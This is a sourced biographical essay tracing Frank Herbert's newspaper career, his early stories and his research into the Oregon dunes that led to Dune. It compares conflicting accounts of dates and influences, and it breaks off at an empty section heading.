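# Frank Herbert: from newspaper journalist to author of Dune

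## Newspapers, politics and early science fiction, 1938–1958

Frank Herbert (1920–1986) was an American journalist and science fiction writer best known for *Dune* (1965), a novel about a young nobleman whom the people of a desert planet take for a messiah. By the time he died, *Dune* and its five sequels had sold more than 12 million copies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Frank Herbert, Author of 'Dune' Series, Dies*. He was in his mid-forties when the novel came out and had spent most of his working life until then at West Coast newspapers.

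Much of what is known about these years comes from Herbert's own memory. Tim O'Reilly's *Frank Herbert* (1981) takes the order of the early jobs from a telephone conversation with Herbert in June 1979, three or four decades after the events. Later reference works rely on *Dreamer of Dune*, a biography by his son Brian, who was born in 1947. The dates in these accounts often conflict. Old newspaper files are better evidence where someone has read them, as has been done for one paper, the Santa Rosa *Press Democrat*.

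### From Tacoma to Santa Rosa

Herbert learned journalism at his high school in Tacoma, Washington, where a local reporter ran the student paper like a professional newspaper. In his teens he filled in for reporters on summer holiday. He spent one of those summers, around 1938, at the *Tacoma Ledger* as a copy and office boy who also did some reporting, according to HistoryLink's *Herbert, Frank Patrick (1920-1986)*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of Washington State history. At 17 he sold a Western story for $27.50, but editors rejected his next two dozen stories.

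In 1939 Herbert went to southern California and got a job at the *Glendale Star* by lying about his age. (Lewis, in *Franklin Patrick Herbert Jr. (1920–1986)*, an Oregon Encyclopedia entry, puts this paper in Oregon, but O'Reilly and HistoryLink put it in California.) He then worked at the *Oregon Statesman* in Salem, where he took photographs, edited copy, wrote features and helped in the advertising department. Lewis adds that Herbert covered the state capitol in 1940 and 1941 and met Oregon politicians through that work. O'Reilly places the *Statesman* job later, after Herbert's wartime service as a Navy photographer. Both could be right if he worked there twice. After the Navy he worked at the *Oregon Journal* in Portland, and in 1945 he moved to the *Seattle Post-Intelligencer* so that he could attend the University of Washington by day and work the night desk.

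He left the university after one year without a degree. In a writing class there he met Beverly Stuart, whom he married in 1946. She supported his career emotionally and also worked as an advertising copywriter while he took breaks from newspapers to look after the children and write. His next two employers, the *Seattle Star* and the *Tacoma Times*, both closed. A former Tacoma colleague then telephoned from California to offer him a job at the *Press Democrat*. The date of this move, at least, is firm, because the *Press Democrat* reported the suspension of the *Tacoma Times* on April 1, 1949, and Herbert's name appeared in the *Press Democrat* before the end of that month.

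### The *Press Democrat* on microfilm

Erik Jorgensen, a journalism student in Santa Rosa, searched the paper's clippings and microfilm for Herbert's work. In Bohemian's *Sci-Fi Pioneer*, he reported 138 articles and more than 200 photographs. His later count, in *Frank Herbert, PhotoJournalist*, was 160 signed articles and 200 sets of photographs. Herbert must have written more articles than either count, because Jorgensen's *Frank Herbert* (2013) found that in 1949 the paper credited most stories only to a "Staff Correspondent".

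Herbert's first signed piece ran on April 25, 1949, under the headline "14-Year-Old Bride Misses Death by Hair's Breadth!" A girl had jumped from her 16-year-old husband's truck before it stopped, and an oncoming car hit her, cutting her head. Much of the story described how her hair had caught under the front wheels, which explains the headline. Just Car Guy's *Frank Herbert, the author of Dune, got his start in writing* (2021), a blog post drawn from the *Press Democrat*'s retrospective, adds that colleagues teased him for embellishing routine car accidents.

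Other stories required more research. On July 1, 1949, Herbert reported that the telephone company was trying to improve its service, and four days later he reported how hard it was to break down the company's expense statements. That same month he published a two-part history of a 1920 lynching, in which a mob hanged the killers of a local sheriff. He was a general reporter on a small daily, and he liked odd angles. He took the photographs for a feature on the town dump, where workers had found silverware, money and a human skull, and in August 1950 he described a drive to the nearby town of Occidental as a mock-surrealist trip into the fourth dimension.

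Jorgensen goes further and traces parts of *Dune* to individual articles. In May 1950 Herbert rode in an Air Force jet that covered in four minutes a distance he had just driven in 45, and Jorgensen connects this with the novel's navigators, who fold space. In July 1952 Herbert photographed five men loading a 685-pound taxi driver, bed and all, into a moving van. Jorgensen links this to the floating belts that hold up the novel's fat villain, Baron Harkonnen. These connections are guesses, and Jorgensen cites no remark by Herbert to support them. Anyone who searches 160 articles for similarities to a very long novel will find some.

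The case that journalism shaped Herbert's fiction in general is much stronger, since he made it himself. He told O'Reilly that he habitually gathered large numbers of facts before letting his imagination work on them, which he called "loading the computer". He also said that his characters behaved like real people because he had sat in the rooms he described. Two of his novels began as research for magazine features.

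### The Slatterys

In Santa Rosa, Herbert also got an education he had not found at university, from two psychologists, Ralph and Irene Slattery. He and his wife met them at a local church, where they happened to sit next to Ralph at a talk Irene was giving. Ralph worked at the Sonoma State Hospital and examined people for the courts in hundreds of cases, relying more on long interviews than on theory. He had trained as a Freudian and also held a doctorate in philosophy, so he talked about the German existential philosophers Heidegger and Jaspers. Irene had studied in Zurich under Carl Jung, the Swiss psychiatrist who held that all people share a collective unconscious, a layer of inherited images beneath their personal memories. She practised as a Jungian analyst.

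Ralph convinced Herbert that psychology is about particular people first and systems second. Irene made him better at reading non-verbal communication, especially when a speaker's posture, gestures and tone reveal something different from the words. The couple also introduced him to Zen Buddhism. Herbert said that they "really opened a university for me". In a 1978 interview with O'Reilly, Ralph Slattery described the relationship more modestly, as a friendship of shared interests. The couple influenced Herbert so much that he briefly set up as a lay analyst himself.

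Herbert left Santa Rosa in September 1953, according to Jorgensen, to start a writers' colony in Mexico with Jack Vance, an established science fiction author. Other accounts date his departure from the paper to 1954 or 1955, but Jorgensen is the one who has been through the files. Herbert and Vance sold nothing they wrote together in Mexico.

### Selling to the magazines

By then Herbert had settled on science fiction, which he saw as placing no limit on the settings a writer could invent. In the early 1950s that meant writing for magazines, the most important to him being *Astounding*, edited by John W. Campbell. The February 1956 issue of Astounding Science Fiction (1956) gives a fair idea of how the market worked. A copy cost 35 cents and a year's subscription $3.50. Campbell answered readers' letters in print, and that month they were arguing over his theory that long, dull highways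 hypnotise drivers. He also published readers' rankings of the stories in an earlier issue, so authors learned quickly and publicly how their work had been received. The lowest score won, with Eric Frank Russell's serial first at 1.19 and a Vance story second at 2.04.

A novel could earn money several times, first as a serial, then as a hardback and then as a paperback. The same issue advertised the winner of a $6,500 award that the publisher Simon and Schuster and the rival magazine *Galaxy* had offered for the best original science fiction novel of 1955. Most writers earned far less. *Esquire* paid Herbert $200 in 1945 for a war story, the first he published under his own name, and in the early 1960s he was still making only several hundred dollars a year from all his writing.

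Herbert's agent in New York was Lurton Blassingame. Herbert told O'Reilly that he approached Blassingame in 1944, after hearing that the agent wanted new writers, and that he came to rely on him for a detached editorial view of his work. HistoryLink says Herbert did not hire an agent until 1954, on his first visit to New York. The earlier date comes from Herbert himself, and the 1954 trip may have been when the two men first met.

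Herbert never wrote much short fiction. According to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Herbert, Frank*, he published fewer than twenty stories in the decade from 1952 and made no significant impact with work shorter than a novel. Two of the early stories are still worth reading because they contain ideas he kept using.

"Looking for Something?" appeared in *Startling Stories* in April 1952. Paul Marcus, a stage hypnotist, suspects that the world everyone sees is a hypnotic illusion. He is right, and aliens whom nobody can perceive are farming humans for a glandular secretion that keeps the aliens alive indefinitely. Marcus is about to extract the master command from his assistant's mind when Mirsar Wees, the alien in charge of indoctrination, catches him and gives him new memories as a streetcar driver. Wees then has to file a report, which he words to avoid blame. Herbert remarks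 that such documents look alike on every planet, and that Wees knew the pattern "as another instinct".

"Operation Syndrome", in the June 1954 *Astounding*, is a better story. The entire populations of nine cities have suddenly gone mad. Eric Ladde, a psychiatrist who is building an electronic mind-reading device, discovers that each outbreak came 28 hours after the same singer and her accompanist, Pete Serantis, had played in the city and left. Serantis plays an instrument that works on the same principle as Ladde's machine. It imposes his own disturbed brainwaves on the audience without their awareness and opens them to the collective unconscious, and when he switches it off they have nothing to steady them. Ladde finishes his device too late to save Seattle. He has to face what it shows him about himself before he can draw other psychiatrists into a telepathic network to treat the victims.

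In both plots, people are conditioned without being able to detect it, and the second clearly draws on Irene Slattery's Jungian ideas. The source of Herbert's dislike of bureaucracy is less clear. The story about Mirsar Wees came out two years before he went to Washington, so the dislike probably did not begin there. Herbert recalled that his father, a highway patrolman when the force had little paperwork, would drive a drunk home and tell the man's wife to hide the car keys. Vance told O'Reilly that the Navy's official manual for sailors had also irritated Herbert.

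### Washington, 1954

In 1954 Herbert became a speechwriter for Guy Cordon, a Republican senator from Oregon who was running for re-election. He did research for Cordon at the Library of Congress, and a good deal for himself. He also went to the Army–McCarthy hearings, the televised Senate inquiry into the dispute between the US Army and Joseph McCarthy, a senator known for accusing officials of communism. Herbert sat at the press table, though he had no press credentials. McCarthy was a cousin on Herbert's mother's side, according to HistoryLink, and the two met at a party.

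Cordon lost. Herbert applied to become governor of American Samoa and believed he came close, but the government thought he was not serious enough about a career. He used material from Washington in his fiction. Both his first novel and "Packrat Planet", a December 1954 story about the value of preserving even useless information, drew on the Library of Congress.

### *The Dragon in the Sea*

Herbert's novel *The Dragon in the Sea* grew out of "Undersea Riches for Everybody", an article he researched at the library in 1954 about what people might extract from the sea, including offshore oil, an idea experts then scoffed at. The magazine *Collier's* bought the article but closed before printing it. Back in Washington State, in a beach cabin the family heated with driftwood, Herbert used the research in a story about a submarine. His wife, Beverly, took a job writing fundraising copy for a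 children's hospital so that he could work on fiction full time. *Astounding* ran the story as "Under Pressure" from November 1955 to January 1956, and Doubleday published it as a book in 1956, with slightly saltier language, as Science Fiction and Fantasy Remembrance's *Serial Review Under Pressure by Frank Herbert Part 1 3* (2025) notes.

The story takes place early in the twenty-first century, in the sixteenth year of a war between the United States and the "Eastern Powers". Oil is short, so the American navy steals it from wells in enemy waters, using four-man submarines that tow enormous plastic barges. The last twenty missions have failed to return, and the navy suspects that enemy agents, planted before the war, are switching on hidden transmitters aboard. The crews are also going mad. John Ramsey, an electronics expert from the Bureau of Psychology, joins the submarine *Fenian Ram*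 in place of an officer who has broken down. His secret orders are to find the agent and keep the other three men sane.

Ramsey soon sees that the crew's strength comes from its faith in the captain, Sparrow, a Bible-quoting man who leads prayers before the voyage and stays calm in every crisis. Ramsey's instruments, which secretly track the captain's glandular reactions, confirm the calm, and he diagnoses Sparrow as a religious paranoiac close to collapse. But when the submarine dives towards its depth limit, Ramsey realises he doesn't care what state Sparrow is in so long as Sparrow's skill keeps him alive. This terrifies him and he freezes, and the captain talks him through it. Ramsey still believes the crew's dependence will end in disaster, so he tries to break it by provoking Sparrow at critical moments. This unsettles everybody else first, and Les Bonnett, the first officer, takes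 Ramsey for the spy and beats him unconscious.

When Ramsey confronts the captain with his diagnosis, Sparrow accepts it: "I'm nuts in a way which fits me perfectly to my world." He sees sanity as the ability to swim, which means knowing what different waters require, and thinks the men who crack are those who cannot change from one water to another. Ramsey collapses into a foetal ball and wakes with a theory that the crews have come to treat the submarine as a womb and dread the return to the surface as a birth. The traitor turns out to be the engineer, José Garcia, whose wife and children are in enemy hands. McNelly (2019) recounts in *The Dragon in the Sea by Frank Herbert* that Garcia dies saving the ship from an atomic accident. Ramsey says that "security stifles communication" and recommends less secrecy and public honours for the crews, so that their two lives are no longer sealed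 off from each other.

That line probably owes something to the hearings Herbert had watched the year before. The book also shows the Slatterys' influence. Ramsey reads his shipmates through their movements, such as a hand rubbing a neck or a tightness in the shoulders, and readers have to understand the men from the same clues. But Herbert's later hostility to leaders is barely visible. Sparrow deserves his crew's trust. It is the expert who needs humbling, and at the end Ramsey tells his superior that he is going to "stop posing as a messiah".

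Herbert liked to say that he wrote from experience, but he had never been near a submarine. The technical detail in *The Dragon in the Sea* still convinced people. An anonymous letter-writer who claimed to be a retired naval officer denounced him as a traitor with communist connections. In 1958 a British firm brought out a flexible oil barge called the Dracone, from the Latin for dragon, and O'Reilly, citing the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, states that its inventor acknowledged the novel. Classics of Science Fiction's *The Dragon in the Sea by Frank Herbert* (2025) calls the novel's towed bag of oil silly and the book terribly dated, but finds the characters intriguing.

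### Reviews and money

Reviewing the book in the July 1956 issue of *Astounding Science Fiction*, P. Schuyler Miller predicted that it was "certainly going to be one of the top books of 1956". His praise should be discounted somewhat because the magazine had serialised the novel. But Anthony Boucher praised it in a rival magazine, and the *New York Times* compared it to the sea stories of C. S. Forester and Herman Wouk, according to an essay quoted on the blog Isegoria. The same essay reports that readers found the mixture of thriller, science fiction and psychology confusing and that sales were modest. O'Reilly calls the novel "an immediate hit", though his judgement may have been influenced by the friendship he formed with Herbert while writing his own book. Both accounts could still be right, since a novel can please a magazine's regular readers as a serial and sell poorly as a $2.95 hardback.

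There was no International Fantasy Award for 1956, although many accounts say the novel shared it. O'Reilly discovered the error by checking a published history of the prizes. Herbert had been puzzled by the supposed award because nobody had ever notified him of it, and he knew of it only from a British newspaper clipping that a friend had sent.

The book did not free Herbert from other work either. He spent $300 of the Doubleday advance on a 1940 Cadillac hearse and drove the family back to Mexico to write a second novel. The advance ran out before they had paid their debts, no publisher took the new book, and they had to borrow from relatives to get home.

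In 1956 Herbert again supported himself through political work, writing speeches for two Oregon Republicans: Phil Hitchcock, who was running for the US Senate, and Phil Roth, who was running for the House. That year a campaign acquaintance told him about a government project to stop the sand dunes near Florence, Oregon, which eventually led to *Dune*. In 1958 he walked into the Republican headquarters in Tacoma and got a job on William Bantz's campaign against Washington's Democratic senator, Henry Jackson, who won almost 70 percent of the vote.

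## The research, writing and publication of Dune, 1953–1966

### The dunes at Florence

Florence lies near the mouth of the Siuslaw River on the central Oregon coast, and in the first half of the twentieth century sand threatened its houses, railway, highway and port. The dunes had always gone through active and quiet periods, but settlers made the problem worse. *Dune(s)* (Gaspar de Freitas, 2021) describes how they burned and logged the forests, ploughed the land and grazed cattle on the plants that held the soil. Rivers then probably carried more sediment to the beaches, and the wind blew it inland. Engineers also built stone jetties at the river mouths, and sand piled up beside them. *Power over Spice Is Power over All* (Griffiths, 2024) cites a government handbook's estimate that the southern jetty at the Columbia River, farther north, created more than 3,000 acres of new beach between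 1885 and 1940.

The remedy was to plant European beachgrass. Workers put up a fence for the sand to pile against, then planted the grass along the crest of the new dune. Its roots held the sand in place while its stems caught more as it blew past. Beachgrass grows faster when sand partly buries it, so it caught still more sand and built a tall, fixed ridge behind the beach, which cut off the supply of sand to the land beyond. The wind scoured the loose sand there down to the water table, and rushes, willows and eventually forest took over. Foresters planted 47 acres between Florence and Coos Bay from 1910 to 1916. Federal agencies began a much larger programme in 1948, which is probably the one Herbert saw.

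Herbert wanted to write a magazine article about efforts to stop moving sand dunes, called "They Stopped the Moving Sands". In a 1957 letter to his agent, Lurton Blassingame, he wrote that waves of sand could do as much damage to property as a tidal wave (Jefferson Public Radio, 2021) and could "swallow whole cities, lakes, rivers, highways" (Isegoria, *Dune's Half-Century*, 2015). His outline compared dunes to ocean waves that might move twenty feet a year instead of twenty feet a second. Veronika Kratz, who wrote about his notes and drafts for NiCHE, a Canadian environmental history network, found that he meant to build the article around Thomas Flippin, a local conservationist with the government's Soil Conservation Service.

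The outline also wrongly called the Oregon work the first enduring answer to shifting sands in all history. Gaspar de Freitas points out that Europeans had been stabilizing dunes with plants for more than two centuries, and that San Francisco had used beachgrass in 1869 to make what became Golden Gate Park. Blassingame rightly thought the article needed more research.

Sources disagree about whether anyone asked Herbert to write the article. O'Reilly calls the trip a newspaper assignment, and the essay on Isegoria says he accepted a commission. Outside/In's *The Disappearing Dunes of Dune* describes an unsuccessful proposal. That fits the surviving papers much better, since they consist of an outline, research notes and letters in which Herbert tried to interest his own agent. He never finished the article.

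The date of the visit is less certain. Herbert gave one of his earliest long accounts of writing *Dune* in February 1969 to Willis McNelly, an English professor who taught the novel, and said that the visit was in 1953 (*Frank Herbert 1969 Willis E. McNelly DUNE Tape Interview*). Immerwahr (2021), in *The Quileute Dune*, prefers this date because Herbert added that he had the idea with him in Mexico, where the family lived in 1955 and 1956. But later in the same conversation Herbert accepted McNelly's suggestion that he was not clear on dates. Herbert's research notes include a report that Flippin wrote in 1956, and the letter to Blassingame and the chartered flight over the dunes that Lewis and others describe both date from 1957.

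All this makes 1957 the much more likely year for the visit. Herbert may have taken a different part of *Dune* to Mexico, the part about messiahs.

### File folders and 200 books

Herbert researched the subject as he would have researched a long feature. He opened file folders, and each source led to several others. He soon had too much material for an article or a short story. He went from studying sand dunes to studying deserts, and he told McNelly that from there a science fiction writer could easily imagine a planet that was all desert.

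He then read about desert peoples. In 1969 he named the Arabs, the Navajo and the peoples of the Kalahari in southern Africa, who impressed him by using every drop of water. Their example inspired the stillsuit, the garment in *Dune* that filters its wearer's sweat into drinking water. Herbert adapted the language of the Fremen, the novel's desert people, from colloquial Arabic. He told O'Reilly that a familiar language would persuade readers that something of their own world had survived into the distant future. O'Reilly also traces the Fremen's skill at guerrilla war to the Apache and their code of honour to the Bedouin.

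Herbert recalled reading over 200 books, but he did not always remember his sources. In 1969 he could not recall the source of one of his favourite lines in the novel, which defines ecology as the understanding of consequences. O'Reilly traced it to *Where There Is Life*, by the ecologist Paul B. Sears.

Many religions began in deserts, so Herbert's reading led him to deserts as well, and to T. E. Lawrence, the British officer who fought alongside Arab rebels against the Ottoman Empire in the First World War. Herbert believed that if Lawrence had died at the crucial moment, the Arabs would have made him a god and swept across the whole Arabian peninsula. He thought Western powers had long exploited this kind of faith by sending missionaries ahead of them. In *Dune*, the Bene Gesserit, a secretive order of women, plants legends about a coming saviour on many planets in case one of its members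 ever needs them.

### The ecologist and the messiah

According to O'Reilly, an early version of the novel had a hero much like Lawrence. He was an outsider who joined the desert people and used their religious fervour to carry out his own plan to make the planet green, which would take hundreds of years.

The hero of the published novel is instead Paul Atreides, the fifteen-year-old son of a duke. He lives in a far future that has had no computers since an ancient revolt against thinking machines. The Emperor sends the family to rule Arrakis, a desert planet and the only source of melange, or spice, the most valuable substance in the empire. Their enemies, the Harkonnens, kill the duke with the Emperor's secret help. Paul and his mother, a Bene Gesserit, escape to the Fremen, who believe he is the saviour in the legends that the Bene Gesserit planted among them. He leads them to victory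 and takes the throne, though his visions have shown him armies killing across the universe in his name.

Paul came from Herbert's other idea, a long novel about the messiahs who periodically convulse human societies. Herbert believed that superheroes were disastrous, by which he meant leaders so admired that people hand their judgment over to them. "I decided to put the two together," he told McNelly, because no story should have only one thread, and he could play religious and ecological ideas against each other. The ecologist remained as a secondary character, Kynes. O'Reilly compares him to John the Baptist, with Paul as Jesus.

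Herbert told this story in different orders. In 1969 he said that the dunes came first and led him to religion. In *Dune The Banquet Scene Read By The Author Frank Herbert* (1977), the sleeve notes to a recording, he said that "it began with a concept" about messiahs and that he went to Florence while preparing for that book. He repeated this order in an essay for Omni (1980). He gave the 1969 version closer to the event. By 1977 he had published two sequels about the damage Paul does, and he admitted in the sleeve notes that the passing years tend to refine what a writer originally intended.

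The papers only partly support O'Reilly's account of the early version. Immerwahr went through the undated drafts and found none with the ecologist as the main character, though he considers it plausible that one existed. He did find a Dr Bryce Kynes, an off-world expert in "dry land biology" who regards legends merely as clues to a people's origins. Herbert evidently tried several plots. In another early outline, which his son Brian and Kevin J. Anderson later expanded into a short novel called *Spice Planet*, two noble houses compete to produce spice, and the story deals mainly with decadence and drug addiction.

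Between the drafts and the book, Herbert reduced Kynes's part, made him the Arrakis-born son of an off-worlder, gave him a Fremen name, Liet, and killed him halfway through. Kynes dies alone in the desert, understanding exactly what is happening to him. Herbert called this the turning point of the book. Beverly Herbert, who joined in the 1969 interview, thought it very important that the planet kills the ecologist.

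### From beachgrass to sandworms

The ecology of Arrakis is the best example of how Herbert turned his research files into fiction. He started with what he had seen in Oregon. In the novel, the Fremen plant poverty grass on the downwind sides of old dunes so that its roots mat the sand and the wind cannot move it. Once the dunes are stable, tougher plants follow, then insects, birds and small mammals to open up the soil, and finally crops such as cotton, melons and coffee. The plant list mixes saguaro cactus from the American desert with lupines, shore pines and Scotch broom, which now covers much of the shore at Florence.

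Herbert also used a principle he had found in Sears, the "law of the minimum", under which the necessity in shortest supply limits growth. A field that lacks water yields little, however much sun and good soil it has. On Arrakis he made water so scarce that it controls everything else, including clothing, manners and funerals. He later said that the law was also the theme of the novel's banquet scene, in which the duke's enemies and supporters dine together.

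Arrakis needed some water if it was ever to turn green, but that water had to be out of reach. Herbert therefore invented the sandtrout, a small leathery creature that seals water in underground pockets. It does so because it will grow into a sandworm, hundreds of metres long, and water is poisonous to the adult. Herbert defended the idea to McNelly by pointing to the mosquito, which lives in water at one stage of its life but would die in it at another. The worms also explained how such a dry planet could have so much sand. On Earth it takes moving water to make large amounts of sand, but on Arrakis the worms make it.

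Herbert then made the worms indispensable. They produce the planet's oxygen, and their life cycle produces the spice, which gives people a reason to live in such a harsh place. Bringing water to Arrakis would kill the worms and destroy the source of the planet's wealth, so reclaiming the desert becomes a dilemma. O'Reilly writes that even ecological technology can go wrong when people take one element, such as water, out of context. Something similar has happened in Oregon. The beachgrass spread far beyond the areas where people planted it and crowded out native plants, and volunteers now pull it up so that the sand can move again.

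Herbert may not have intended such a warning at first. In a working draft, Kratz found a passage, which Herbert later cut, where the duke tells Paul to think of himself as "a farmer with an entire planet as your farm". Kratz argues that Herbert then saw ecology as a practical science for making land productive, much as the conservationists in Florence did, and that readers have projected his later environmentalism back onto the book. She is persuasive about the drafts, but the published novel, in which the desert kills the man who wants to improve it, casts more doubt on such projects.

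### Howard Hansen and the Quileute

In the mid-1950s Herbert had worked for a senator who favoured logging, had promoted undersea oil and had taken a job with a timber company in Tacoma. Immerwahr argues that he became more doubtful largely because of a friend, Howard Hansen, who had grown up among the Quileute, a Native American people on the coast of Washington State. Hansen was not an enrolled member of the tribe, but Quileute families had raised him on their reservation at La Push, and an elder had taught him its history. He and Herbert met in Seattle shortly after the Second World War and became so close that the Herberts made him godfather to their son Brian.

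In 1958 Hansen began a memoir about La Push, where loggers were turning one of the wettest forests in the country into mud and stumps. Herbert read the manuscript and gave him advice. Hansen gave Herbert a book about ecology. He told Herbert that white men were "eating the earth" and would turn the whole planet into a wasteland like North Africa. Herbert answered that the planet would become a "big dune".

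Herbert and Hansen were certainly friends, and Herbert had already shown sympathy for Native Americans in 1951, when he used a *Press Democrat* review of a James Stewart western to accuse the federal government of violating the Genocide Convention in its treatment of more than eleven Indian nations. The evidence for what Hansen contributed to *Dune* is weaker. The exchange about the "big dune" comes from Brian Herbert, who was a boy in 1958 and published it in 2003. Hansen's widow told Immerwahr in 2020 that her husband felt he had supplied many of the novel's ideas. When Frank Herbert discussed his sources at length with McNelly, he mentioned the Navajo but not Hansen or the Quileute.

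If Brian Herbert's account is right, the conversation also took place when Frank Herbert already had his desert planet in mind. Hansen could well have changed how Herbert felt about scientists who remake landscapes, and Brian says that the environmentalism of *Dune* was based partly on their discussions. Much less evidence supports Immerwahr's closer parallels, such as the one between the Fremen's sandworms and the whales that Quileute hunters once harpooned.

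Griffiths adds a second person, Wilbur Ternyik, who was descended from a Clatsop chief and showed Herbert around the dunes at Florence. In USC Dornsife's *How 'Dune' became a beacon for the fledgling environmental movement*, Griffiths even says that Herbert learned about ecology from Ternyik and Hansen and not as a journalist. But Herbert met Ternyik while researching an article. Ternyik had also worked on the government's dune experiments since he was sixteen, so the tour gives no basis for separating Native knowledge from official science. Griffiths does not think the Fremen represent any single people.

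### Writing the book

Herbert said that writing *Dune* took about two years, after the research was done. He wrote it in California while working at the *San Francisco Examiner*. In 1977 he recalled supporting the family as a newspaperman during the years of preparation. A 2015 essay in *The Guardian* gives more credit to Beverly Herbert, who was the main earner while he wrote the novel and put her own writing aside to produce advertising copy for department stores. Her salary paid for his writing time, as it had when he wrote *The Dragon in the Sea*.

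Herbert reused some ideas from his short fiction. In "Cease Fire", which *Astounding* published in January 1958, a soldier invents a device that detonates explosives from a distance and believes he has ended war. His superiors realize that armies will go back to swords, poison and germs. In *Dune*, personal force fields stop bullets, so people also return to older weapons and fight with knives, even though their society has spaceships.

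Herbert thought hard about how the prose would sound, and he wrote some passages as haiku or other verse, then expanded them to set the pace. The story starts slowly, gathers speed throughout and stops abruptly, so that the reader "skids out of the story trailing bits of it". He ended it this way, and left matters such as the worm's life cycle partly unexplained, because he wanted people to go on inventing after the last page, as children play at being characters from *Treasure Island*.

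### *Analog*

John W. Campbell, who had by now renamed *Astounding* as *Analog*, bought the first part of the novel for $2,295. On June 3, 1963, he wrote to Herbert and urged him to tone down the powers of the young hero, Paul, who can see the future. Herbert replied five days later with a long explanation of how Paul perceives time. Paul still has visions in the finished novel, but they don't show him everything that matters to him.

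*Analog* ran this part as "Dune World" from December 1963 to February 1964. At least one reader, P. M. Strain, complained to Campbell, apparently because the story seemed to stop before it was over. Herbert agreed completely, and in a letter of January 29, 1964, which RR Auction later sold, he explained that the serial was only the first third, that another 120,000 words were coming, and that he had added the ending to "tie it off". The rest appeared as "The Prophet of Dune" from January to May 1965. Herbert told the novelist Norman Spinrad that he had always conceived the two serials as one novel.

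In the same letter, Herbert complained that publishers considered 50,000 words the ideal length for a novel and acted as if they wanted 40,000. His own was about 215,000 words long. Immerwahr, following Brian Herbert's biography, says book publishers rejected it 23 times; Lewis says 22, and other accounts say nearly 20. The totals may differ because Herbert submitted the book in more than one form.

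### Chilton, the prizes and the money

Chilton, a Philadelphia company best known for car repair manuals, finally accepted *Dune*. Sterling Lanier, an editor there who also wrote science fiction, had read the serial and offered an advance of $7,500, more than three times what *Analog* had paid for "Dune World".

*Analog* had printed almost all of the story in two serials, along with summaries Herbert wrote to remind readers of earlier instalments. For the book, he revised the text, joined the serials together, and added a glossary and several appendices. One appendix, which *Analog* never ran, sets out the Fremen's planting scheme stage by stage and makes the fullest use of his research for the abandoned article. It also describes the planet as "afflicted by a Hero", a hint about Paul that many readers missed.

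Chilton published *Dune* in 1965, printed 2,200 copies and did little to promote it. A reviewer in the *Detroit Free Press* called it a "sort of third rate Civil War novel". But in 1966 American science fiction writers voted it the first Nebula Award for best novel, and members of the World Science Fiction Convention gave it the Hugo Award, which it shared with a novel by Roger Zelazny. Herbert told McNelly that he had not written it with prizes in mind.

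The awards did not make Herbert rich, and he still had his newspaper job. Chilton waited three years to print more copies. In February 1969 Herbert reckoned that *Dune* had earned the family about $15,000 since the first sale. The Chilton advance and the payment for "Dune World" would account for about two thirds of that. A figure of $20,000 by 1968 also circulates, but his own is probably more reliable. He said that a science fiction novel usually made between $5,000 and $7,000 in its first year on sale, so *Dune* had done well for the field.

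## From newspaper editor to full-time novelist, 1959–1976

### The *Examiner*

Herbert remained a newspaperman for several years after *Dune* won its prizes in 1966. The family had moved to California in 1959, when Beverly Herbert became advertising manager of a department store in Stockton. According to HistoryLink, he joined the *San Francisco Examiner* after she moved to a store in San Francisco. O'Reilly dates his start at the paper to 1959, which leaves little time for Stockton.

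He worked as a writer and editor on *California Living*, the *Examiner*'s magazine section. On July 28, 1968, it published his article "2068 AD", which looked a century ahead. When the paper asked him to be its wine writer, he refused until he found someone to teach him how to make wine as well as drink it. According to William Touponce's *Frank Herbert* (1988), he also worked as a ghostwriter, including for the linguist S. I. Hayakawa, whom he came to dislike thoroughly.

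The job helped his fiction in small ways. A critic and book editor at the *Examiner* told him about new books that might help his research. Deadlines had also taught him to write without waiting for inspiration. He told Turner (1973), in *Vertex Interviews Frank Herbert*, that when he reread his work he couldn't tell the pages that had come easily from those he had forced himself to write. After finishing *Dune* he took a short leave to write fiction full time, but soon went back to the paper. He published five more novels between 1966 and 1968, including *Destination: Void*, about a crew that has to build a conscious computer, but he still needed the salary.

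### Seattle

In February 1969, when McNelly interviewed him, Herbert was living in Fairfax, north of San Francisco. Later that year he moved to Seattle and became the education writer of the *Post-Intelligencer*, where he had worked the night desk in 1945. A former *Examiner* colleague had just taken over as editor and wanted his help.

From 1970 he also lectured at the University of Washington, which he had left without a degree. His course, Utopia/Dystopia, was about the myth of a better life, which he thought influenced everything from people's clothes to their votes. He began by asking students to define "human" and nudged them towards his own view, that most societies define it as "like me" and so find it easier to kill people who are different. He gave everyone an A because he thought grading interfered with learning. In an interview with MacKenzie (1977), he said he used to swear several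 times in the first classes to dispel the students' illusions about him.

By now he was writing and speaking regularly about the environment. He edited *New World or No World* (1970), a book of interviews that came out around the first Earth Day, a nationwide environmental demonstration held that April. In 1969 he had told McNelly that Western people try to subdue nature by collecting enough data about it, and had complained of finding plastic bleach bottles on one of the wildest beaches in Washington State. He didn't think people should leave land alone, but he told Turner that anyone who changes it should do so "with an eye to the future, and with a little loving care".

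In 1972 the Herberts bought a farm of about six acres near Port Townsend, Washington, where Herbert wanted to show that people could live well on much less energy. "I felt I had to put my hands where my mouth was," he said. He planned a pond with trout, frogs and wild rice.

The reference entry *Frank (Patrick) Herbert*, in Contemporary Authors, lists Herbert as a consultant on social and ecological questions in Vietnam and Pakistan in 1971, and as director and photographer of a television programme, *The Tillers*, in 1973. Another account dates the consulting to 1972. He visited Java around the same time and came back convinced that its population of 80 million would crash within fifteen years. The island's population kept growing instead.

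### When he left newspapers, and whether he reported from Vietnam

Biographers disagree about whether Herbert gave up newspaper work in 1969, by 1971 or in 1972. He left the *Examiner* in 1969, and O'Reilly treats his job at the Seattle *Post-Intelligencer* as a brief favour to a friend. HistoryLink says he had quit his last newspaper job by 1971. Touponce and Contemporary Authors both say he worked at the *Post-Intelligencer* until 1972, the year he moved to the farm, and that is the most likely end of his regular employment. High Country News' *Bullets, Arrakis, cowgirls and the blues* repeats a former colleague's memory of him on the staff in the mid-1970s, but she may have been thinking of the special articles he occasionally wrote for the paper after he left.

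Lewis's claim that he was in Vietnam in 1966 as a correspondent for Hearst, which owned both the *Examiner* and the *Post-Intelligencer*, is much more doubtful. The Los Angeles Times obituary also called him a Hearst correspondent in Vietnam but gave no date. Touponce's chronology for 1966 lists three novels and the Hugo Award, but not Vietnam. Contemporary Authors puts him there only as a consultant, in 1971.

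He was working for a Hearst paper in 1971, so he may have sent back articles from the consulting trip, and someone may later have misdated them. A signed dispatch would settle the question, but until one is found, the consultancy is the safer account.

### Distrust of government

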